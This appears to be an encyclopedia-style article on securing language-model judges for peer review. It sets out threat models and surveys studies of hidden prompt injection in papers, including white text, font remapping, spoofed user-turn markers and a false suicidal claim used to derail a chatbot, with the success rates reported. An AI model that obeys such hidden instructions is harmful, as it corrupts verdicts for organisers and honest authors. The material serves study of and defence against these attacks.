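# Whether large language models can be made secure enough for peer review and other high-integrity evaluation

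## What high-integrity evaluation is and how a language model performs it

Peer review is the assessment of research by other experts in the same field. Journals, conferences and funding agencies rely on it to decide which research to publish or fund. It grew out of the learned societies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and became common only in the mid-twentieth century. Reviewers and organisers have recently begun to give parts of the process to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

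An LLM judge is a large language model used to review, score, rank or accept another person's work. Employers use LLM judges to sift job applications, and AI developers use them to score the output of other AI systems. In each case, the people being judged gain from a good verdict. A researcher who asks a chatbot for private comments on a draft has no reason to deceive it, but may have a strong reason once the chatbot's opinion counts towards acceptance.

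### From submission to decision

At a journal, an editor rejects some manuscripts immediately, sends the rest to a few referees and decides after reading their reports. In computer science, conferences do much of this reviewing. They review full papers, and acceptance counts as final publication. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is among the largest. In 2026 it had 17,886 reviewers for 24,661 papers by 76,159 authors, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

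ICML's instructions to its area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers, describe how a submission is reviewed. Authors uploaded their papers by 28 January. The area chair checked that each paper had four qualified reviewers, who then had four weeks to review it. Each reviewer gave the paper a score from 1 to 6 and rated their own confidence. Some reviewers always miss the deadline, so the area chair recruited emergency replacements to reach the minimum of three reviews. Authors could respond to the criticisms from 24 March, and reviewers had to justify their final recommendation in light of the response. The area chair then wrote a meta-review, which summarises the reviews and discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs went over the borderline cases and compared standards across area chairs. The programme chairs made the final decisions, and authors were notified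 on 30 April.

A reviewer therefore only advises. ICML told its area chairs to work from the content of the reviews, not just the average score, so a corrupted review has to get past several other people before it changes an outcome. How often that would happen depends on how closely those people read.

ICML accepted 6,552 papers, or 26.6%. Kim and colleagues call peer review high-stakes because it determines which research is recognized and affects researchers' careers, funding and later opportunities. Even an author who eventually publishes elsewhere loses the months until the next deadline.

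### Accuracy, reliability, security and legitimacy

A high-integrity evaluation must follow the merits of the work even though people with a stake in the verdict have a motive to corrupt it. Examples include peer review, grant awards, hiring and examinations. Such an evaluation needs four properties: accuracy (the verdict is right), reliability (the same input gets the same verdict each time), security (an interested party cannot steer the verdict) and legitimacy (the people being judged accept who is judging them). People often offer evidence for one property as evidence for another, but an evaluation can have some of them without the others.

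Take accuracy first. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the judge agrees with human experts, and this count can flatter a useless judge. At ICML 2026, 73.4% of papers ended in rejection or withdrawal, so a program that rejected everything without opening a file would have matched 73.4% of the outcomes. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

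Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate that chance would produce, given how often each party gives each verdict. For the program that rejects everything, both are 0.734 and κ is zero. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. On one widely used set of paired chatbot answers, the best judge agreed with the human experts on 84.9% of the pairs where the experts had a preference, but its κ was only 0.511. Peer review adds another difficulty because there is no answer key and human reviewers often disagree with each other.

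Getting the same verdict from a judge on repeated runs does not show that the verdict is correct. A judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first is perfectly reliable but has no accuracy. Norman and colleagues found milder cases among real models. Two of their judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, yet the order of the answers strongly influenced both. Qwen favoured one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. These are small or low-cost models, and Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger one, showed almost no such bias.

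A judge that gives steady verdicts can also miss changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLM judges by making two kinds of small edit to the material they assessed. Some edits altered only the surface and should have left the verdict unchanged, while others altered the quality being assessed and should have changed the verdict. Judges that were steady under surface edits scored an average of 0.945 for keeping their verdict when they should and 0.319 for changing it when they should. The second score is more worrying for scientific review, because a broken proof may differ from a sound one by a single line.

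Tests of accuracy and reliability normally use ordinary submissions, whereas security depends on how the judge handles submissions chosen by an attacker. The attacker picks the submission the judge is most likely to get wrong and may try many versions before sending it. A judge could be right about 95 honest papers in 100 and wrong about every paper whose author had learned the judge's weakness. Reliability can even help such an author, because if the judge responds to the same text in the same way every time, a trick that works in private tests will probably work on the real submission.

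Legitimacy does not follow from the other three. In 2026, ICML let authors choose whether their reviewers could use LLMs, and Kim and colleagues report that authors required LLM-free reviewing for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%). The alternative was fairly mild. It allowed reviewers to use LLMs to understand a paper or polish their own prose, but not to evaluate the work. Authors who demanded the ban also had to be willing to review under it themselves. Some of them may have been worried about errors or confidentiality, so the figure does not measure objections of principle alone, but it does show that a large minority of authors will refuse even limited assistance. A better model would not necessarily change their minds.

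### How a language model produces a review

An LLM works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces the review. If the instructions require a score out of six, the model generates the digit the same way as the sentences around it.

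The picking step is one source of unreliability. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token over the most probable one. Studies that Norman and colleagues cite found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

Before a model can review a paper, software has to convert the paper into a form the model can process. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence did this for 22,977 papers in its 2026 round, using a system described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). The system first brought all images to the same resolution. A text-recognition program then converted each PDF into plain text with simple formatting marks, because in early trials the main model, OpenAI's GPT-5, misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. GPT-5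 received this text along with the PDF, which was supplied as both extracted text and page images.

The system first gave the model a base instruction to write a factual review without scores or recommendations, and explained how to use the two versions of the paper together. It then ran five stages, on the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check results in two of these stages and search the web for related work in another. Each stage received the prompts and findings from all earlier stages. Finally, the model drafted a review, criticised the draft against the paper and revised it. A second model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language, and people inspected the ones it flagged.

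Each call to the model has much the same form. The organisers' instructions, the author's paper and the model's own earlier findings form one long sequence, which the model continues. A passage in the paper that distorts the first stage's findings can therefore affect later stages both directly and through those findings.

Nothing in this sequence authoritatively marks which words are instructions and which are material to evaluate. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the design of current models. An LLM first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. The word "accept" gets the same embedding whether a programme chair wrote it in the instructions or an author wrote it in the paper. Developers add markers, such as special tokens around the document or a sentence telling the model to treat what follows as data, and they train models to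 give the organisers' instructions priority. But the model still has to infer each word's role from context, much of which the paper's author controls.

Zverev and colleagues built an experimental alternative that applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of all data tokens, so that from the start the model represents data differently from instructions. On one test of planted instructions, the average share of successful attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. The missing marker is evidently part of the problem, but adding one did not stop every attack in the fairly small models they tested.

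Ordinary software handles this better. A database can receive commands and data through separate channels, so that text arriving as data can never run as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that LLMs may never allow an equally complete fix, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The article gives the example of a recruiter's scoring system that obeys a hidden line in an applicant's CV. A human referee who found such a line would know at once who had written it and why. A capable LLM will often work this out too, but its design does not guarantee it.

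### Why organisers are tempted

Conferences are considering LLM judges despite these weaknesses because there are too many papers for the available reviewers. Kim and colleagues report the growth in submissions at ICML and at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives comparable figures for NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, and Biswas and colleagues give them for AAAI.

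| Conference | Earlier submissions | Later submissions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 277% |
| CHI | 3,182 (2023) | 6,730 (2026) | 112% |
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 128% |
| AAAI | about 15,000 (2025) | over 30,000 (2026) | about 100% |

Submissions are still rising. *Insights Into the Papers Track First Round Outcomes* (Mayer, Freeman and Zaga, 2025) reports that submissions to CHI grew from 4,046 in 2024 to 5,014 in 2025, then to 6,730 the year after, the steepest increase of the three years.

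Each of these papers needs several reviewers. ICML's main track alone received 90,822 reviews in 2026, a little over five per reviewer. The International Conference on Learning Representations received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people (ICLR, 2026). AAAI needed a committee of more than 28,000 people, nearly three times the size of the previous year's. ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, say in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions.

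Requiring authors to review helps only when the authors are qualified. ICLR found that about 20% of the papers submitted to its 2026 conference had no author serving as a reviewer. For 2027, it will accept at most one such paper per author. It has also capped submissions more generally. ICLR says it set these limits because rapid growth has strained the review system.

The AAAI system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. AAAI added them to the human reviews and replaced no reviewer. Other organisers are still gathering evidence. NeurIPS, for example, designed an experiment for its 2026 round that randomly assigns participating reviewers to work with or without an LLM. But the speed and low cost give a conference short of thousands of competent reviewers an obvious reason to go further and let the model's opinion influence decisions.

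Whether an LLM should perform high-integrity evaluation depends on whether anyone can secure it against people who benefit from a wrong verdict and, if the protection is only partial, on when it is still worth using.

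## Who would corrupt a verdict, and what they can do

Whether an LLM judge is secure depends on who is trying to corrupt it. A threat model is a description of that attacker: what they want, what they know about the evaluation, which parts of it they control, how many times they can try, and what they lose if caught. A defence that works under one threat model can be useless under another. For example, a filter that looks for the words "positive review" will stop an author who copied them from social media, but not one who knows about the filter and uses other words.

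An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of tries. Suppose a trick has an attack success rate of 5%, meaning that one attempt in twenty gives the attacker the result they want. An author who can try only once will probably fail, but one who can test n versions in private will find at least one that works with probability 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ, if the attempts are independent. For 50 versions, that is about 92%. The chosen version may still fail on the real judge, which may have different instructions, but its chances are much better than 5%.

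Six parties have a reason to corrupt or neglect a verdict and some means of doing it.

| Party | Goal | Knowledge and control | Tries | Cost if caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author who pastes in a known trick | Acceptance | A phrase copied from others; the submitted file | One per submission | Rejection, a misconduct record |
| Author who tests drafts on the same model | Acceptance | The model's name or a good guess; the file and a private copy of the model | As many as they can pay for | None for testing alone |
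| Author who only polishes for the machine | A higher score | What LLM judges tend to favour; the wording | As many as they like | Usually none |
| Reviewer who delegates to a chatbot | Less work | The paper, the chatbot and the request | Every paper assigned | Deleted reviews, rejection of their own papers |
| Insider or colluding group | Helping allies, sinking rivals | Possibly names and instructions; reviews or accounts | Many papers, many rounds | Severe, but hard to trace |
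| Supplier or updater of the model | Commercial advantage, or no bad intent at all | The model itself | One change reaches every paper | Lost customers, if anyone can prove it |

### What each party can do

An author needs no skill to paste a ready-made instruction to the model into a manuscript. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the preprint site arXiv and found 18 papers with instructions hidden by means such as white text. Ten only demanded a positive review, seven of them in identical words. Three told the model to recommend acceptance, two made both demands, and three dictated which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

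The penalties for hiding prompts in papers have risen. In 2025 ICML found a handful of accepted papers with hidden prompts but kept them because the conference was about a week away, according to ICML's *Publication Ethics*. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, which applied in 2026, organisers may reject every submission by an author whose paper contains a prompt injection, even if some co-authors knew nothing about it. They also keep a list of offenders, which other conferences and journals can request.

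The author who tests drafts is an adaptive attacker, one who can probe the judge and adjust. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, write the procedure as:

sᵢ₊₁ = μ(sᵢ, f(M′, ρ′, sᵢ))

Here sᵢ is the current draft, f is the review that model M′ writes when given instructions ρ′, and μ is the author's edit in response. The author's model and instructions may differ from the real reviewer's. The loop runs in private, so organisers see only the last draft. Some research systems already automate this loop. *Agon* (2026) describes one that revises papers to raise an LLM reviewer's score while requiring that they still read like human scientific writing. Without that requirement, the score could rise while the draft turned into what the paper calls a "paper monster".

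An author who only polishes a paper may use the same loop without hiding anything. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reworded 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 to state their claims more cautiously or more boldly. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 then scored each version out of 10. Cautious wording lowered a paper's score by 0.39 points on average, while bolder wording did not raise it. A careful author could therefore benefit from deleting honest caveats, and organisers would struggle to write a rule against that.

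Reviewers who delegate reviews to an LLM usually don't care whether the paper is accepted, but they create a risk by putting the author's text into a chatbot that the organisers neither chose nor tested. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that organisers detected 506 reviewers who had used an LLM after agreeing not to, and that ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. If no reviewer delegated and the organisers ran no LLM judge of their own, instructions hidden in a paper would have no effect.

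Insiders have more direct means. In another test, Wang and colleagues added one sentence to the judge's instructions, saying that the paper came from a lesser-known institution. Scores for the unchanged papers fell by 0.72 points on average. An outside author can't edit those instructions, but someone on the organisers' technical staff might. Wang and colleagues also describe how groups could flood a topic with fake submissions, so that a system trying to balance topics turns away genuine ones. They class this as possible in theory and give no real case. Where an LLM checks the human reviews, colluding reviewers could also write theirs to fool it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) treats this separately from attacks on an LLM's criticism of the paper.

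The model's supplier could deliberately favour certain work, or an outsider could plant documents in the model's training data. Wang and colleagues know of no confirmed attack of this kind on collections of academic papers. They simulated a milder version by giving the judges slanted summaries of related work. A flattering summary raised Gemini's scores by 0.16 and a hostile one lowered GPT-5.1's by 0.31, while the other two combinations had no significant effect. An ordinary update seems a more likely problem. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through a review round, the organisers will be using a judge they haven't tested. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, advises journals to keep both the prompt and the model under their own control.

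### Three reasons to hide an instruction

Authors may hide instructions for reasons other than cheating. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, define three threat models, of which only the last is malicious:

- Ignore: the conference bans LLM reviewing, but the author suspects that some reviewers do it anyway. The author wants the chatbot to produce nothing useful, so that the reviewer has to read the paper.
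- Detect: the author wants the chatbot to leave a mark in the review that proves someone gave it the paper. The reviewer must not notice the mark.
- Exploit: the author wants a favourable review and a recommendation to accept.

All three assume an "honest-but-lazy" reviewer who has no preference for accepting or rejecting the paper, does not plan to read it thoroughly, and will base the review almost entirely on what the chatbot writes. The author doesn't know which chatbot the reviewer will use or what the reviewer will ask it, but can guess that the reviewer will pick a free, popular one that accepts PDFs.

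To get realistic prompts, Collu and colleagues asked researchers at four European universities how they would ask a chatbot to write a review. Four replied, with prompts ranging from 130 words to more than 1,000. The main test used 26 papers that ICLR had rejected, since a rejected paper leaves more room for an undeserved good review. The team hid five instructions in each paper, one at a time, in tiny white text, and submitted every combination of paper, instruction and prompt to GPT-4o ten times. This produced 5,200 reviews, plus 1,040 of the unaltered papers, all through the ordinary chat interface. The team also ran smaller tests of other models on two of the papers.

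The two Exploit instructions were a request for the highest possible scores and a statement that the model was a reviewer who wanted the paper accepted. The two Detect instructions were requests to replace Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones and to mention the irrelevant "Collins Theorem". The Ignore instruction was a false statement that the user was suicidal, meant to make the chatbot offer help instead of a review.

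| Hidden instruction | GPT-4o (26 papers) | o3 (2 papers) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: average rating out of 10 | 7.93 | 6.40 | 7.23 |
| Exploit, highest scores: average rating | 9.79 | 9.39 | 7.78 |
| Exploit, favourable reviewer: average rating | 9.01 | 8.22 | 8.19 |
| Detect, Cyrillic letters: success rate | 78% | 100% | 63% |
| Detect, Collins Theorem: success rate | 35% | 99% | 49% |
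| Ignore: success rate | 100% | 100% | 35% |

Claude Sonnet 4's upload limit was too low for a full test. A specially written Ignore instruction worked on it in all 40 attempts, but only after dozens of other formats had failed.

The first row of the table is as troubling as the rest because GPT-4o gave papers that ICLR had rejected an average score of nearly 8, which one of the four reviewing prompts defined as a "clear accept". The Exploit instructions mostly strengthened recommendations to accept. A lazy reviewer using GPT-4o would have judged these papers poorly even if every author had been honest.

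Technical knowledge made a large difference. Each instruction began with the kind of marker developers use to show where a user's message starts, so that the model might mistake the hidden text for part of the reviewer's request. Without the marker, the Cyrillic instruction's success rate on the two papers fell from 90% and 95% to 0% and 5%. Collu and colleagues also tested five short, unmarked instructions that people had found in real preprints. Average ratings stayed between 7.74 and 7.88, compared with 7.81 for the clean papers. Authors who pasted these in risked a misconduct finding with almost no effect on their ratings, at least if their reviewer used GPT-4o. A much longer instruction, which matches the text hidden in three of the papers Lin found, did raise the average to 8.58.

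Not knowing which chatbot the reviewer would use was a smaller obstacle. When the team put three versions of the Ignore instruction in the same paper, each written for a different model family, the attack still worked every time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 43% of the time on Gemini.

The Exploit instructions failed when the reviewer's request told GPT-4o to reject the paper. Under that request, clean papers received average scores of 3.23, and papers with Exploit instructions averaged 3.58 and 3.40. An author's hidden text can steer a chatbot whose user is indifferent to the verdict, but a hostile reviewer who writes the request has more control over the result and doesn't need to hide anything in the file.

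These tests ran between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced all four models. The results for o3 and Gemini also rest on only two papers. The tests are good evidence of what a determined author could do to a mid-2025 chatbot, but weaker evidence about a current one.

### How authors, reviewers and organisers affect each other

An author's decision to cheat depends on what reviewers and organisers do. *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) models this with an Author-Reviewer-Organizer framework that treats peer review as a strategic interaction. Authors want acceptance and can hide instructions in their papers. Reviewers want to save effort and can delegate the review to a language model. Organisers want sound decisions and can plant their own instructions to expose reviewers who delegate.

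The author's side of this comes down to a rough calculation. A purely self-interested author will hide an instruction if

u × a × r × V > d × L

where u is the chance that an LLM reads the paper, a is the attack success rate, r is reliance (the probability that a changed LLM output changes the final decision), V is the value of acceptance, d is the chance of detection and L is the loss that follows. Reviewers who delegate raise u. Organisers can lower u by catching them, lower r by having people check the reviews, or raise d and L through screening and penalties. Penalties do little about an author who only polishes, because d is close to zero when there is nothing hidden to find.

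Torrielli and colleagues ran 5,600 experiments on NeurIPS and ICLR papers published before November 2022, when capable chatbots were not yet widely available. ChatGPT followed instructions hidden in the papers in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) adds that the team used 100 papers and uploaded them through the standard web interfaces, as a reviewer would. Neither the study's abstract nor Torrielli's account gives the model versions. Each product has run on many models, so readers can't tell which one the percentages describe or whether they apply to its successors.

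The two headline figures also combine attacks with instructions that organisers might use for defence.

| Hidden instruction | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Write a favourable review | 92.9% | 85.6% |
| Write a harsh review | 52.8% | 79.0% |
| Refuse to review | 80.3% | 89.8% |
| Insert a disguised marker phrase | 90.3% | 88.8% |

A fifth instruction sent the reviewer to a website that could log the visit. Instructions at the start of a paper worked better than those at the end, by about 14 percentage points for ChatGPT and 10 for Gemini.

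The figures for favourable reviews may overstate the attack's effect, since chatbots can be generous without being told to be, as GPT-4o was with the rejected ICLR papers. The harsh reviews are stronger evidence that the attack works. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, human reviews of the rejected papers averaged 0.816, because even critical referees write politely, while Gemini's steered reviews averaged −0.007.

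Torrielli concludes from the similar success of attacks and defences that organisers' hidden markers cannot be reliable unless manipulation is too, because both depend on the chatbot obeying text inside the paper. This conclusion is sound for the chatbots the team tested. If a conference's own marker turns up in a review, an author's instruction could probably have reached the same chatbot. The conclusion is less certain to hold in general, because developers might train a model to refuse requests for undeserved praise, which conflict with writing an honest review, while still following harmless requests to include an odd phrase.

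### Is a hidden instruction an attack if the author calls it bait?

Some authors caught with hidden instructions have said that they were setting a trap for reviewers who break the rules. One of them explained this to the computer scientist Nil Mamano in an interview for *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025). The author compared the instruction to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who has been stealing it, since nothing happens unless somebody breaks the rules. The author also had a grievance about an earlier paper. Two reviewers had leaned towards accepting it, but the third recommended rejection in a review that the author was fairly sure an LLM had written, and the editors had not brought in a replacement. The conference had no explicit rule against hidden prompts.

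ICML instead compares the hidden instruction to a bribe, which is misconduct by the author who offers it even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. Lin points out that someone who only wanted to expose LLM use could have told the chatbot to review a completely different paper, yet all 18 papers asked for praise or acceptance. The excuse is also convenient, because the author gets a good review if nobody notices the instruction and can call it a test if somebody does.

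The critics have the better argument, because a hidden instruction to praise the paper doesn't expose the lazy reviewer and gives the author an advantage over honest competitors. Mamano's interviewee admitted that in hindsight a neutral instruction would have been better, but worried that an obvious one would alert the reviewer, who could then work around it. That is a fair objection to an instruction that makes the chatbot refuse, but not to one that makes it include an inconspicuous phrase that identifies the review as LLM-written. ICML's 2025 statement expressly accepted hidden prompts meant to detect LLM use. Defending the demand for praise as a trap also assumes that any reviewer who uses a chatbot is breaking the rules. ICML's more permissive 2026 policy let reviewers use one to help them understand a paper, and a demand for praise could distort that legitimate help.

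An instruction to praise the paper is an attack, whatever reason the author gives, though a real grievance might justify a lighter penalty. Lin argues that the attempt is misconduct even when it fails. That is the right standard for deciding whom to punish, but estimating how many verdicts are wrong requires knowing whether the instruction worked.

### Is an instruction to refuse self-defence?

An author who inserts an instruction that makes the LLM refuse to review a paper isn't asking for special treatment. Where a conference bans LLM reviewing, the author can argue that the instruction only holds the reviewer to the rules and gets the paper the human review it was promised. This is the motive behind the Ignore threat model.

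The argument fails where the organisers use an LLM themselves. At AAAI, an author who instructed the LLM to refuse would have been trying to escape a check that every other paper had to face, perhaps to hide a flawed proof. Even under a ban, reviewers may be allowed to use a chatbot for some purposes, such as background research.

Crude attempts to stop a chatbot from reviewing a paper may fail. When Collu and colleagues hid a plain request not to review the paper, GPT-4o did not follow it in any of 80 trials. A hidden message falsely presenting the user as suicidal did work, but a reviewer who sees the chatbot respond to that message may be alarmed and may not guess why it happened.

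Leaving such measures to organisers also limits confusion among reviewers. For its 2026 round, NeurIPS hid its own instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. One reviewer, Sören Auer, found them and at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had added them, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports. If authors could add instructions too, reviewers would find it even harder to tell a trap from an attack. ICML now forbids authors to include any text intended to manipulate an LLM, a rule broad enough to cover text that makes the LLM refuse to review. Such text is self-defence where LLM reviewing is banned and sabotage where it is part of the process, but in either case the organisers are better placed to act.

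### Does a public model name give attackers a free practice copy?

AAAI has published the name of its main model, GPT-5, which anyone could pay to use. An author can therefore privately test and edit a paper against something close to the system that will judge it. Hatzel and colleagues tested the most favourable case for the author, in which author and judge use the same model and instructions, and found that in some settings repeated testing and editing raised scores for 36% of 984 papers.

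But the model is only one part of a judge like AAAI's, which also had its own instructions and several stages of review. Hatzel and colleagues found that agreement between LLM and human reviews varied substantially with the model and the prompt, so an attack that works in an author's own tests may still fail in the actual review. Authors also have a legitimate interest in knowing what is judging their papers, and outside researchers can't test a model without knowing which one it is.

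Secrecy would not protect the organisers much either. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to revise rejected papers in response to reviews. A separate AI reviewer not involved in the revisions also scored the later versions higher, so at least some of what an author gains by practising on one judge carries over to another. Some of that gain is honest improvement, since the revisions fixed 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was carried out, though only 2 of 18 in its ideas. An author who tests a draft on an AI reviewer may therefore be making changes that a good referee would request.

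Naming the model publicly lets attackers rehearse on it, though the rehearsal is imperfect and not quite free. Organisers should still publish the name and design their defences on the assumption that attackers have the model, since an author who guesses it correctly can rehearse whether or not it is announced. They can make rehearsal less reliable by keeping the exact instructions private and changing them each round.

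## Hidden instructions in submitted documents

An author can hide an instruction in a paper without testing the draft on any model, and hope that an LLM reads it. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints, papers that authors post online before formal review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science.

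An associate professor at KAIST who co-wrote one of the papers told Nikkei that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the team would withdraw its paper from ICML. KAIST said it had not known about the practice and would draw up guidelines on AI. A Waseda professor who also co-wrote a paper with hidden text defended it to Nikkei as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI".

Lin counted 18 cases of hidden instructions. On 7 July, Lin searched for known phrases on four other preprint sites and in published papers and found no cases there. The true number is probably higher, because an author can add the instructions for reviewers and delete them before posting the paper publicly, and a search for known phrases misses new wording.

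Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, had already suggested the idea on social media the previous November, according to TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review*. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls it an obvious extension of the hidden text that job applicants put in their CVs. In early 2023, researchers had also hidden text on their own web pages to make Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeat false information.

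### Why the reviewer and the model see different papers

Security researchers distinguish between direct and indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker writes the request that goes to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions into material the model will process. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) points out that authors can use only the indirect form, because they cannot control what a reviewer types into a chatbot.

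The trick is possible because a PDF stores the characters of its text together with directions for drawing them, such as position, size, colour and font. The viewing program follows those directions, so a reviewer can't see white words on a white background. A text-extraction program usually collects the characters and ignores their colour and size, so the hidden words come out looking like any other text. The chatbot's software then adds the extracted text to the reviewer's request.

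Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested which tools pass on hidden text. ChatGPT and a common extraction library passed on both white text and tiny text. Google's Gemini web service passed on neither, apparently because it read the pages as images. Mistral's text-recognition program passed the text on when given the PDF, but not when given images of the pages. Reading pages as images therefore blocks these two tricks, although Keuper expects slightly more elaborate ones to get past it.

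A subtler method alters the font. A font file links each stored character to a shape, and an attacker can change those links so that the page shows a harmless copyright notice while the extraction program reads an instruction. This method needs no white text, and even a careful reader sees nothing odd unless they copy the passage and paste it elsewhere.

Supplying page images doesn't keep out hidden instructions if the model also receives the extracted text. AAAI's 2026 system supplied both, so words not visible in the images could still have reached the model.

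### How far hidden praise moves the verdict

Keuper measured the effect on 1,000 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2024. Ten models, told that ICLR accepts fewer than 25% of papers, reviewed the converted text of each paper using the conference's own form. They reviewed three versions of each paper: the original, one that began with a short text praising the paper and asking for high scores, and one that began with a short text calling it bad and asking for low scores. Keuper counted ratings of "borderline accept" or higher as favouring acceptance, and 43% of the human reviewers' ratings met that threshold.

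| Model | Favourable, no instruction | Favourable, told to praise | Favourable, told to criticise | Ratings not on the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
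| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

Without any inserted instruction, six of the ten models favoured at least 85% of the papers, about twice the human rate. An author whose reviewer used one of these models therefore had little to gain by adding an instruction to favour the paper. The instruction to criticise better shows how much control the inserted text had, since it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 94% to zero. GPT-5 mini, the only model that started near the human rate, moved to 100% or to zero depending on the instruction.

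Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek appear immune to hidden instructions, but more than half of their ratings were numbers that the form did not offer. Keuper suggests that a model's ability to follow instructions precisely makes it easy to manipulate. If these three models resist hidden instructions only because they also ignore the reviewer's, they are not much use as judges.

*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) found a larger jump using one urology paper and three altered versions of it, with flaws planted in the methods, the results or the discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed the versions 30 times under each condition. White text calling the article excellent and recommending acceptance without revision raised the acceptance rate from 0% to nearly 100% for all three models. Average scores out of 5 rose from 4.00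 to 4.99 for Claude, from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini and from 3.14 to 4.85 for GPT-4o mini.

The 0% baseline makes the change look bigger than it was, since Claude already gave the paper 4 out of 5 without hidden instructions. Repeating the test on versions of a single paper shows how consistently a model follows such instructions, but gives little evidence of how many other papers they would work in.

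The effect on the written criticism may matter more. With the hidden text, the share of reviews that caught every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. For flaws in the methods, it fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. An area chair who relies on the content of the reviews is poorly protected if the hidden text also removes the criticisms.

Asking for a strict review did not stop hidden text from influencing the models. Claude and Gemini still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never recommended acceptance, but it recommended only minor revisions for every manuscript and still raised its scores. The study's 2025 preprint, *Invisible Text Injection*, also tested a review request that told the models to reject the paper. With that request, the hidden text had no significant effect on scores, much as Collu and colleagues found with GPT-4o, but the models still missed more flaws.

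### Instructions to reject

When a model already tends to review papers favorably, it is hard to measure whether it follows hidden instructions by asking for a good review. Two experiments avoided this problem by hiding instructions that went against the model's likely verdict.

Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, hid an instruction on the first page of each of 484 papers accepted by ICML. The instruction, written in English, Japanese, Chinese or Arabic, was to reject the paper and give it a low score. A Llama 3 model running on a laptop then read the first 6,000 characters of each paper and returned a score out of 10 and a verdict.

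| Language of the instruction | Average change in score | Papers with a harsher verdict |
|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% |

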